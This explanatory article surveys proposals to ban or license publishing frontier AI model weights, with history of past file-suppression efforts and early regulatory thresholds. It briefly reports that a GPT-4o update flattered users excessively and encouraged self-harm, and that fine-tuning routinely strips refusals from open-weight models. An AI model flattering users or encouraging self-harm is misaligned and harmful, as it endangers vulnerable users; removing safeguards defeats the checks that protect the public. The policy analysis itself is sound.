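# Proposals by AI safety advocates to ban or license the publication of frontier model weights

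## What publishing model weights means and what a ban would regulate

Since 2023, several AI safety organisations have asked governments to ban the publication of the most capable AI models or to require a permit for it. A current AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who has the weights file can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep this file on their own servers, while others release an open-weight model by putting the file online for anyone to download. The proposals cover the open-weight release of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

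Gladstone AI set out a plan to restrict the publication of model weights in a 2024 report for the US State Department, and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, drafted sample bills. ControlAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the campaigns for a pause in AI development have included limits on publishing weights in wider plans to slow or halt advanced AI. Some opponents of these limits also believe advanced AI is dangerous.

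### Weights and access to them

The developer sets the weights by training the model on an enormous number of examples, adjusting the numbers after each batch so that the outputs improve slightly. The numbers "encode what a model has learned", according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. Text models process their examples as tokens, which are short fragments of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, as weights are usually called when counted. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, but copying the finished file costs very little.

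Most people use a model without having a copy of its weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through an API (a connection between programs), and the developer's computers run the model and return an answer. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Someone who downloads the weights can run and fine-tune the model without the developer's involvement.

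The phrase "open source" can be misleading here, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, so outsiders can run and change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Many also attach a licence with conditions of use. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that such conditions have much effect, citing the allegation that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although Meta's licence forbade it.

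### What a developer gives up

A company that hosts its model can watch how people use it, check who its customers are and close accounts. It can do none of this when someone runs a downloaded copy. Firms that rent out computers may still provide some oversight, because many users run open-weight models on rented machines and the firms may know which model is running.

Publishing weights also lets users remove a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that screen inputs and outputs. The filters are separate programs, so a user with the weights can run the model without them. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but further training, called fine-tuning, can undo them. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *Open Technical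 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Users also find prompts that get around the refusals of hosted models, but in those cases the developer can respond.

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI releases to show that a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer update or withdraw the copies people have downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which is downloaded more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI could publish a better version, but nobody would have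 to install it. Hugging Face could delete the file, which would stop many casual users but few determined ones. Mistral AI, a French developer, released Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server from which anyone could delete it.

The largest models need far more hardware than a home computer has, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the danger from frontier releases comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Users of very large models also tend to depend on commercial data centres, to which a government can send takedown requests.

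### The argument for deciding before release

The advocates' case runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can recall weights once strangers have copied them.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards.
3. The capabilities of published models keep growing, and at some point will include serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.
4. So somebody has to judge the danger before release, because no later decision can undo it.

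Hardly anyone disputes that releasing model weights is irreversible. Even Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, who are sceptical of much of the evidence for restrictions, say so in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024).

The second point holds for refusals but is less certain for knowledge that a model never acquired. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this resists harmful fine-tuning ten times better than defences added afterwards. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful ends before releasing it and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. Casper and colleagues still expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. If so, a developer can influence only how much fine-tuning and data that takes.

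The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. DeepSeek estimates that its V4-Pro trails them by about three to six months on reasoning. Closed models therefore give some advance notice of what anyone will soon be able to download. NTIA calls this interval the "policymaking runway".

The conclusion leaves open who should do the judging, and OpenAI judged gpt-oss itself. To justify a law, advocates must also show that developers can't be relied on to withhold dangerous models. Özcan and colleagues offer a version of this argument when they point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. NTIA warns of another problem, that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction may appear only after somebody has built or released the model. NTIA took this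 as a reason to monitor closely and keep the option of restrictions open, but an advocate of permits can accept the same warning and conclude that permits must be required before that point.

### Marginal risk

The main reply is that a dangerous capability in a published model matters only to the extent that it adds to what people can already do. Kapoor and colleagues call this the marginal risk of open release. An open model that repeats facts about a pathogen already on Wikipedia, for example, adds no marginal risk. They ask analysts to start by naming a specific threat and describing the risk and defences that exist without open models. The next steps are to show what open models add, how easily defences could adapt, and which assumptions the analysis rests on.

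They checked seven earlier studies against this scheme and found six incomplete. When they applied it themselves, they found that the marginal risk was low for automated discovery of software flaws but considerable for faked sexual images of real people, against which they foresaw no good defence. The finding on software flaws describes the models of early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers have.

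A marginal test can miss risk that builds up over many releases, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the frog in slowly heating water. If ten successive releases each raised some risk by 7%, every one would pass a test that blocks increases above 10%, but together they would almost double the risk (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97). Adding a fixed ceiling on total risk would address this.

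The gpt-oss release looks harmless if judged by the capability it added, but less so if judged by how capable models have become. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts OpenAI's results on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The model scored about as well as open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that were already public, so its release added little. However, the best models on the test, some of them open-weight, came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. By that measure, the field looks close to a danger threshold, though nobody has defined one.

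### Why people worried about AI disagree

Part of the disagreement is about which danger to prioritise. Publication clearly makes deliberate misuse easier. Its effect on loss of control, where an AI system acts against its makers' wishes, is harder to establish. Tse and colleagues leave that risk out of their framework because they find "no substantial evidence" that open release worsens it. One of the two organisations behind the framework, Z.AI, develops open models, so it has an interest in the answer. But the point has force, because a system that nobody can control is also dangerous on its maker's own servers. The best reply is probably that a government can order a company to switch off its servers but can't do the same for copies scattered around the world.

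Safety research is one argument against restricting publication. Some of this research, such as work on what happens inside a model as it computes, requires the weights, and researchers outside the large companies mostly get them from open releases. Open weights also spread power, which matters to anyone who fears that a few firms or states will control the technology. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access on its own moves the problem to places where governments have less oversight and control.

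### Two kinds of threshold

A law on frontier models has to specify which models it covers. It can set a compute threshold, based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, or a capability threshold, based on what the model can do, usually measured by a test score.

Compute has the advantage that a developer can work it out before training starts. The standard estimate, which the European Commission (2025) gives in its guidelines to the EU's AI Act, is

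training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating the corrections afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, activates only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for any one token. The usual practice for such models is to count only the active parameters, as *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, and *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, both do. That gives 6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the 10²⁵ threshold above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Counting all 1.6 trillion parameters would give about 3.2 × 10²⁶,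 some thirty times the threshold. The lower figure covers only the first stage of training, but the Commission also counts later stages, which would need to add only about 3% to put the model over the threshold. A statute that uses a compute threshold has to define in advance which parameters and training stages count.

Training compute is also a rough proxy for danger, and it is becoming less accurate. Better methods produce the same ability with less training, and a small model can learn from the outputs of a large one. Users can also let a model work longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design might need only 10²⁴ in another that compensates by using more compute when it runs. With open weights, the user decides how much compute to use at that stage, and the developer cannot cap it.

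Capability thresholds are closer to what people fear, but testing for them requires a finished model. For an open release, the test must also measure what the model can do after a hostile user has altered it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, tried to measure this. Tse and colleagues would set the thresholds lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because no later safeguard will reduce the risk.

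### Four legal designs

A legislature could regulate at least four acts: training a model, publishing its weights for the first time, re-hosting them on a mirror (a copy under somebody else's control), and possessing them.

| Design | Training | First publication | Re-hosting | Possession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright prohibition of release | Stays lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful if the text covers every distributor | Unlawful only if the text says so |
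| Permit before training | Needs a permit | Permit conditions can forbid it | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Permit before release | Stays lawful | Needs a permit | Needs one only if the text covers every distributor | No direct effect |
| Liability after harm | Stays lawful | Publisher may have to pay | Distributor may have to pay | Holder answers for their own misuse |

A ban on publishing weights is the simplest rule to write. The milder version would still let the public use the model on the developer's servers. NTIA also describes a stricter version that would end that access.

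Under a permit system, officials would judge each model instead of applying a flat rule. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study with a co-author from MIRI, compares permits to the US systems for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. A reactor needs one approval for construction and another for operation, and an AI model could likewise need one for training and one for release. Officials would have to decide on the training permit before the model exists, so in practice they would have to rely on compute. They could test the model before deciding on the release permit, but by then its weights could be stolen. Mark and Scher would require approval for hosted access as well as for downloads. They think the US Constitution's protection of free speech probably does not cover weights, though American courts have not settled the question.

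Under a liability regime, the publisher decides whether to release the weights and may have to pay for any harm afterwards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* favours this for commercial distributors and points to the EU's product liability rules, which impose strict liability (responsibility for harm without proof of fault). For someone who accepts the four-step argument, liability comes too late. A victim must also show which model caused the harm, which is difficult when nobody monitors the copies.

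All four designs are difficult to apply to re-hosting and possession. The first publisher is usually a single company that can be located, but anyone who has the file can re-host it from any country. A ban on possession would also have to deal with people who downloaded the weights lawfully before the ban. NTIA therefore expects restrictions to work best on models whose weights are not yet widely available.

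## Earlier attempts to stop digital files from spreading, 1991 to 2023

Governments and companies tried to stop people from sharing particular files long before anyone proposed to restrict model weights. Five well-known attempts between 1991 and 2023 all failed to get the file off the internet, although some changed what companies were willing to sell. The ban on child sexual abuse images has far stronger support and has achieved more, but the images still circulate in huge numbers.

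### PGP and the investigation of Philip Zimmermann

In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which encrypts email so that only the intended reader can open it. He gave the program away, and people in other countries were soon using it. The United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it without a government permit was a crime. In 1993 federal investigators opened a criminal inquiry into whether Zimmermann had illegally exported PGP.

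The inquiry lasted about three years, and PGP kept spreading throughout. Zimmermann also found a way to export it openly by publishing its source code as a printed book with MIT Press in 1995, on the theory that the export rules did not cover books. A reader abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program, as volunteers in Europe later did with a newer version. Prosecutors closed the case in early 1996 without charging anyone.

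Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the same rules in court. The government had told him to register as an arms dealer and get a permit before he put his encryption program online. Judges agreed that this violated free speech, and the case helped push the government to relax the rules, which it had largely done by 2000.

The export rules had more effect on large companies. Netscape offered its web browser in two editions, one with strong encryption for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else, and many Americans ended up with the weaker one because it was easier to get. So for several years the rules kept strong encryption out of much ordinary software, though anyone who looked for it could download PGP.

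### DeCSS and the DVD lawsuits

Film studios encrypted their DVDs with a system called CSS, so that only approved players could show them. Free operating systems such as Linux had no approved player. In October 1999 a program called DeCSS, which removed the encryption, appeared on a mailing list for Linux video programmers. It let people watch DVDs they had bought, but also made the discs easy to copy. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian who was then 15, had devised it with two people who are still anonymous.

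The studios and the DVD Copy Control Association, which managed CSS, pursued people in several courts at once:

- Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen. A court acquitted him in 2003, an appeal court agreed, and the prosecutors gave up in January 2004.
- In New York, eight studios sued Eric Corley, whose hacker magazine *2600* had posted the program. They won in 2001, when an appeals court held that US copyright law forbids distributing software that defeats copy protection, and rejected Corley's free-speech defence.
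- In California, the association sued Andrew Bunner and others for spreading a trade secret. A judge ordered them to stop in January 2000, but in 2004 an appeals court overturned the order, because there was too little evidence that CSS had still been a secret when the judge issued it.

The California ruling is the most awkward for anyone who wants to suppress a file. The association sued within about three months of the program's appearance, but by then copies had spread so widely that they undermined the legal claim.

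Protesters also made it hard to say what counted as a copy. The programmer Seth Schoen described the decryption method in a poem of 465 haiku, and others wrote working decoders a few lines long. The New York ruling still affected businesses. 321 Studios, an American company that sold DVD-copying software, closed in 2004 after courts ordered it to stop selling it, but free programs that did the same job remained available online.

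### The AACS key

HD DVDs and Blu-ray discs used a newer encryption system, AACS. In early 2007, members of an online forum worked out one of its keys, a 16-byte number that made it possible to copy the discs. Starting in April, the body that licensed AACS and the Motion Picture Association of America sent letters demanding that websites remove the number and any links to it. The two organizations argued that the number was itself a tool for breaking copy protection.

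People could share a number that short without a file, by typing it into a comment or printing it on a T-shirt. Digg, a news site where users voted on stories, began deleting posts that contained the key. On 1 May its users flooded the site with the key until the founder announced that Digg would stop deleting those posts. The same day John Marcotte, an artist, published the key as a flag. A colour on a web page takes three bytes, so the flag's five stripes held fifteen bytes of the key, and the characters "C0" in the corner supplied the sixteenth.

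Unlike CSS, AACS let its owners change the key on future discs. They changed it within weeks, but programmers had found the new key before those discs reached the shops. The change could not protect discs that people already owned.

### Defense Distributed's gun files

On 6 May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group co-founded by the law student Cody Wilson, published plans for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. People downloaded the plans more than 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then demanded that the group take them down, using the arms-export rules that had once covered PGP. Defense Distributed complied, but other people had already put copies on file-sharing sites, where they remain.

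Defense Distributed sued the government in 2015. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the group publish, but several states sued to stop it. The dispute over who should regulate such files continued for years, and its outcome had little practical effect on the spread of the Liberator plans.

Later designers made themselves harder for the authorities to target by working without a central publisher. Deterrence Dispensed, a loose online collective formed in 2019, released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic carbine that needs no regulated gun parts. By 2020 the group claimed thousands of members, many of them in places where making a gun without a permit is illegal. Although governments have lost control of the plans, police in those places can still arrest people for making the gun. Manufacture takes equipment and time, and it leaves a physical object to seize.

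### The leak of LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. CyberScoop reported that someone asked Meta to add the torrent link to its page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

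The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 130 gigabytes, roughly eight billion times the size of the AACS key. Someone with an ordinary home connection could still download the file, given enough time.

No law forbade the publication of model weights, so Meta relied on copyright. It began sending takedown requests within days. On 20 March it sent GitHub a notice against llama-dl, a project that helped people download the weights (Meta, 2023). Meta's agent stated that most of the project's copies on GitHub infringed in the same way, and GitHub applied the notice to all 403 projects in the network.

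The owner of llama-dl filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not cover the material. Under US law, a website that receives a counter-notice can restore the material unless the complainant goes to court. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, citing Business Insider, says that GitHub did restore it and that Meta appears to have taken no further legal action. No court therefore decided whether Meta could use copyright to control the weights.

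In June the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how many researchers had received the weights, what had prevented them from passing the weights on, and what Meta had done to track the copies (US Senate, 2023). The senators accepted that open models help outsiders find and fix flaws, but they thought Meta should have known that the model would spread, and they complained that it would now always be available to criminals. The next month Meta released Llama 2 as an open-weight model under a licence that allowed most commercial uses, which left little reason to chase copies of the older model.

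### The ban on child sexual abuse images

Governments enforce the ban on child sexual abuse images more seriously than any other ban on digital files. In most countries possession is itself a crime, so people who keep a copy risk prosecution even if they never share it. DeCSS users faced no comparable risk, because the lawsuits were about distribution.

Countries took time to reach legal agreement. *Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a review of the laws of 196 countries by the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children, found only 27 with sufficient laws in 2006. Its tenth edition counts 138. To qualify, a country must meet at least four of five criteria, such as a ban on knowing possession and a duty on internet providers to report suspected material. Another 48 countries have weaker laws, and 28 of these do not punish possession without intent to distribute. The remaining ten have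 no specific law.

Online platforms find known images by hash matching. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and identical files always give the same string. The procedure works like this:

1. An analyst confirms that an image is illegal.
2. A computer calculates its hash and adds it to a shared list.
3. A platform calculates the hash of each image that its users upload.
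4. If the hash is on the list, the platform can block the image and report the user, without anyone having to look at the image again.

An ordinary hash is easy to evade. IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline that finds and removes abuse images, explains that changing a single pixel produces a different hash. Microsoft (2009) developed PhotoDNA with the computer scientist Hany Farid to solve this problem. PhotoDNA calculates a signature from the picture's essential features that still matches after somebody resizes the image. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology*, from the British communications regulator, points out that such methods compare how images look and cannot tell what they depict. They can therefore match two similar pictures of different things, and they miss a new picture of something already on the list. Fine-tuning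 an AI model evades an ordinary hash just as editing a photograph does, because even a small change to the weights produces a new hash.

Hash matching works well on old material that people keep sharing, and there is a great deal of it. In 2025, companies sent 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Of these, 13.9 million images and 7.3 million videos were unique, so about 62% of the files were repeats. Farid says a PhotoDNA match starts the vast majority of reports.

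Very few people, such as police and hotline staff, have a lawful reason to hold these images, so a platform can remove every match without asking what the user wanted it for. That would not have been possible with PGP or LLaMA, which most people used for harmless purposes.

#### Where the ban falls short

Despite all this support, child sexual abuse material is still widely available. NCMEC has received images of one child more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. According to IWF's *Annual Report 2025*, its hotline confirmed 311,610 reports of abuse material that year and added 317,101 new images and videos to its hash list. The Star's *Websites selling child sex abuse doubled in 2025, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the hotline also found 15,031 websites selling such material, 114% more than the year before. These figures partly reflect how hard the hotline searches, and IWF (2026)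 warns against using its findings to measure how common the material is worldwide, but they do show that the ban has not made it scarce.

Much of the detection is voluntary, which is a weakness. American companies must report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, but federal law does not require them to search for it. At the end of 2025, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. More than 2,000 companies had registered to send it reports, but only about 300 did so that year, and five of them sent over three quarters of the reports.

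Detection also depends on privacy law. In the European Union, platforms need an exemption from privacy rules to scan private messages. When the exemption was missing for a time from December 2020, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. There is no reason to think that abuse fell nearly as much. The exemption lapsed again in April 2026, and governments restored it in July. It still does not cover end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Only the sender and recipient can read messages on those apps, so the company cannot check images on its servers.

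Strict enforcement in one country can also leave the material online in another. Britain hosted only 951 of the web addresses on which the hotline acted in 2025, or 0.30%, while the European Union hosted 63%, according to Digital Watch's *IWF data shows 63% of global child abuse content hosted in the EU*. The hotline attributes Britain's low share to stronger removal rules and close cooperation with the companies involved. But people in Britain can still try to reach sites hosted elsewhere, and people make more copies of the material the longer it stays up.

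### What decides how well a ban works

The cases differ in several ways that affect enforcement.

| File | Size | First publisher | Lawful demand | Agreement between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | Fits on a floppy disk | Known | High | Low |
| DeCSS | Fits on a floppy disk | One of three known | High | Partial |
| AACS key | 16 bytes | Forum members | Some | Partial |
| Liberator plans | Small | Known | Some, mostly in the US | Partial |
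| LLaMA weights | About 130 GB for the largest model | Leaker unknown | High | No ban anywhere |
| Abuse images | Mostly small | Often unknown | Almost none | High |

File size affects casual copying most. A 16-byte number fits in a comment or on a T-shirt, and nobody can search all of those. A 130-gigabyte file needs real storage and takes time to transfer, so fewer people keep copies and fewer places can conveniently host it. LLaMA spread anyway because BitTorrent spreads the work of transferring a file among its users.

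**The number of holders** matters even when nearly all of them are trustworthy. If each person with a file independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with ten holders and over 99% with a thousand (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰). After a leak, the number of holders can grow faster than anyone can send notices. This supports the advocates' case for deciding before release, but it also counts against limited releases to large groups of researchers.

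A file with lawful uses attracts people who will defend it openly. Privacy advocates defended PGP, and Linux users who wanted to watch their own DVDs defended DeCSS. Their support made it easier to find lawyers and willing hosts, and it gave courts a reason to hesitate. When a file has many good uses, even a successful ban harms the people who would have used it well.

Agreement between countries determines how easily a file can move beyond the reach of enforcement. Even though most governments want abuse images removed, a few slow or unwilling hosts can keep copies available. An American export rule on encryption had much less chance of working, since people in many other countries could lawfully write, host and use the same kind of program.

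An identifiable first publisher gives the government someone to stop, but the government has to act in time. The State Department easily identified Defense Distributed, but after two days it was already too late to stop the files from spreading. A rule that exists before publication can deter companies with a lot to lose, as Netscape's release of a browser with weaker encryption suggests, though it did not deter Zimmermann. The famous cases may also make bans look weaker than they are, because when a company obeys the law and quietly decides not to publish, there is no leak or court case to write about. This gap in the evidence is important for a ban on weights, which would mainly bind companies.

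**The value of delay** depends on how the file does harm. Abuse images injure the victim again each time somebody views or shares them, so every removal helps, even if other copies survive. In 2025 platforms took down the images in NCMEC's notices after 2.6 days on average. The AACS key was a secret, and it no longer worked as a lock once one capable programmer had published it. Delay can still help in such cases if the defenders use the time, for example to change the locks on discs that are not yet on sale. A single copy of a model that could help someone build a weapon might likewise be enough in the wrong hands, so a temporary ban would be useful mainly if it gave others time to prepare.

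## The first proposals to cap or license open release, 2023 to January 2024

The LLaMA leak happened just as Congress began to consider permits for advanced AI. On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. Three weeks later the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, sent Meta their letter about the leak. Over the following months several AI safety groups proposed their own rules, some with thresholds low enough to cover models that people had already downloaded.

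### The senators' letter and framework

In a letter to Meta, the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) asked nine questions, including whether the company had considered letting researchers use LLaMA through an API or in a controlled environment instead of giving them the weights. It also asked whether Meta had guidelines for keeping a model from the public, based for example on its capabilities or number of parameters. The senators did not propose such a rule themselves, and they were mostly concerned with ordinary crimes. They complained that LLaMA would write a note from someone posing as a son who needed money, which ChatGPT refused to do. Even so, experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

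Others were asking for a regulator at the same time. In June the director of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, told a House committee that the country might need a new body "to license AI software". In July a group of researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks suggested that governments license the deployment of frontier models, and possibly their development, because voluntary certification would probably not be enough. CNAS (2023), a Washington security think tank, asked Congress in a submission to a White House consultation for a body that could enforce minimum standards for developing and deploying frontier AI.

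NTIA held its own consultation that spring on how to hold AI developers accountable. It drew about 1,447 comments, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023). Some were about oversight in general, while GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, wrote about audits of large general-purpose models. A duty to pass an audit or meet a standard can in effect ban the publication of weights if the standard requires something that only a model's host can do, such as withdrawing the model after release. Much of the later argument was about rules of this kind.

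Blumenthal and Hawley announced their own plan on 8 September. According to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023), it would have restricted work on models like GPT-4 to companies with a government licence. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, reproduces the roughly one-page text in *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose" models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence they would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, keep control of their data and report incidents. The body could audit them, and people harmed by a model could sue.

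The framework does not mention open weights, and it sets no compute threshold or penalty for working without a licence. A developer could probably have met the licensing conditions and still published its weights, since testing a model and reporting known incidents do not require control over every copy. The export clause would have been harder to satisfy, because it called for legal limits on the transfer of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries, and people in those countries could download openly released weights too. A strict reading would have ruled out open release of any model that counted as advanced.

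The Center for AI Safety's *The Landscape of US AI Legislation* reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed the framework at a hearing, but added that the details still needed work. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but the year ended without a bill.

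### The Center for AI Policy's first thresholds

The Center for AI Policy introduced itself in August 2023 with a plan to give the US government a "stop button for AI". A federal authority would track advanced hardware, issue permits for advanced AI systems and shut down frontier development in a clear emergency. Developers would also face strict liability for extreme harms. The group believed governments would probably need to hold back unsafe AI for several years.

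A permit system has to define which models need a permit, and the group's first attempt quickly ran into problems. When the Center for AI Policy (2023) advertised for staff that autumn, readers on the forum LessWrong examined its definition of frontier AI. A model had to meet only one of several criteria, which included scoring 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects on which guessing scores about 25%, and being trained on at least a trillion tokens.

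The Center explained that it had set the MMLU threshold just above the 68.9% scored by Llama 2, then the best open-weight model, because there was little point in regulating weaker models when people could simply use Llama 2. But Meta had trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens, so the token test covered the model that the MMLU threshold was meant to exempt. Readers named half a dozen other open model families that the token test would also cover, and pointed out that dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70% on MMLU.

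The Center dropped the token test during the discussion and promised to exempt existing open-weight models, saying it did not want to put them "back in the box". It also planned a fast-track exemption for clearly safe models, and lower tiers in which developers would only have to report. It had claimed that its rules would not affect the vast majority of AI developers, but after criticism it said instead that they would currently cover only a few leading laboratories and people working with those laboratories' models. Critics replied that thousands of developers, researchers and hobbyists worked with those models.

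The Center gave two reasons for setting the threshold so low, even though it thought that probably no current model could cause a catastrophe. First, nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, so the regulator needed authority over a wide set of models even if it restricted few of them. Second, if governments ever stopped AI development, people would carry on from the best open-weight model they had, so the Center did not want that model to keep improving.

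The second reason is more revealing because it would justify limiting even open models that posed no danger by themselves. It also depends on a halt, since someone who expects development to continue has much less reason to hold open models at the 2023 level.

The critics' best practical objection was to the number of models an agency might have to approve. Hugging Face listed 3,276 models under the name Llama 2. The agency might examine each one and become hated, or approve nearly all of them with little scrutiny. Some also argued that requiring a permit for unreleased models would violate free speech, or that nobody could enforce the requirement.

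A reader more sympathetic to regulation argued that the problem would get worse. Suppose training becomes dangerous at 10²⁷ FLOP with current methods, and methods become twice as efficient each year. Ten years later, 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to produce the same model, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. To remain effective, a threshold therefore has to start low or fall over time, while cheaper hardware allows more developers to reach it. On this argument, a rule that initially covers a few companies will cover much of the field within five or ten years.

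On 18 October the Center's director put the proposal to the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US president. Larsen (2023) wrote that companies should need a licence before they "develop or deploy a new frontier AI model". The regulator would decide whether the planned safety and security measures were good enough. The memo gives no thresholds and never mentions open weights, although the proposal would affect them. The Center's later permit bills were more explicit.

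### 1a3orn's list

In January 2024 the blogger 1a3orn published an essay rejecting the claim, often made by defenders of AI safety groups, that these groups wanted to restrict only a few future models. The essay lists proposals that would have covered models already in use. 1a3orn counts a rule as a ban if nobody could comply with it and still publish the weights, even if the rule does not mention publication.

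The entries below follow the essay, except for the Center for AI Policy's first definition, which comes from the discussion of its announcement.

| Organisation or person | Trigger | Open model covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | For example 10²³ FLOP, 80 billion parameters or over 70% on MMLU | Llama 2 | Duties that 1a3orn thought incompatible with open release |
| Center for AI Policy, first definition | 70% on MMLU or 1 trillion tokens, among others | Llama 2, by tokens | Permit from a new agency |
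| Center for AI Policy, later interview | Over 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP or 85% on MMLU | Falcon 180B, by compute | No open release |
| The Future Society | 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP, or 68% to 88% on MMLU | Llama 2 | Continuous monitoring and the power to retract a model |
| Jeffrey Ladish, head of Palisade Research | None | Llama 2, before its release | Government action to stop the release |
| SaferAI's chief executive | Roughly the level of the first LLaMA | Llama 2 | Not specified |
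| PauseAI | For example 1 billion parameters | Every version of Llama 2 | Approval before training |
| StopAI | 10²³ FLOP | Larger versions of Llama 2 | An end to such models, open or closed |

The compute figures are mostly accurate. By the standard estimate, training the largest Llama 2 took 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, more than eight times the Center for AI Safety's example threshold of 10²³. Falcon 180B, from a state-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴, just over the Center for AI Policy's later threshold. But the smallest Llama 2, with seven billion parameters, took about 8.4 × 10²², so a rule set at 10²³ would not have covered the version that was easiest for hobbyists to run at home.

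The Center for AI Safety had sent its proposal to NTIA in the 2023 consultation. The center described 10²³ FLOP as about the amount used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and said the figure would change as algorithms improved. 1a3orn naturally took this to mean that the figure would fall. The center also said the rules would "only regulate a small fraction of the overall AI development ecosystem". That may have been true if one counted every image classifier and weather model, but it did little to reassure people who worked with language models.

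The Future Society, a think tank, wrote its plan for the EU's AI Act, which was then under negotiation. According to 1a3orn, the plan required "Absolute Trustworthiness" from Type-II models and obliged providers to be able to "retract already deployed models". The retraction duty is the clearest example of a ban by implication, because no publisher can recall downloaded weights. The group's own summary, *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), describes Type-II as the cutting-edge class and estimates that it included about ten providers. It confirms that these providers would have to meet every listed requirement. It also promises separate measures for governing open source, so the group presumably expected some open models to remain.

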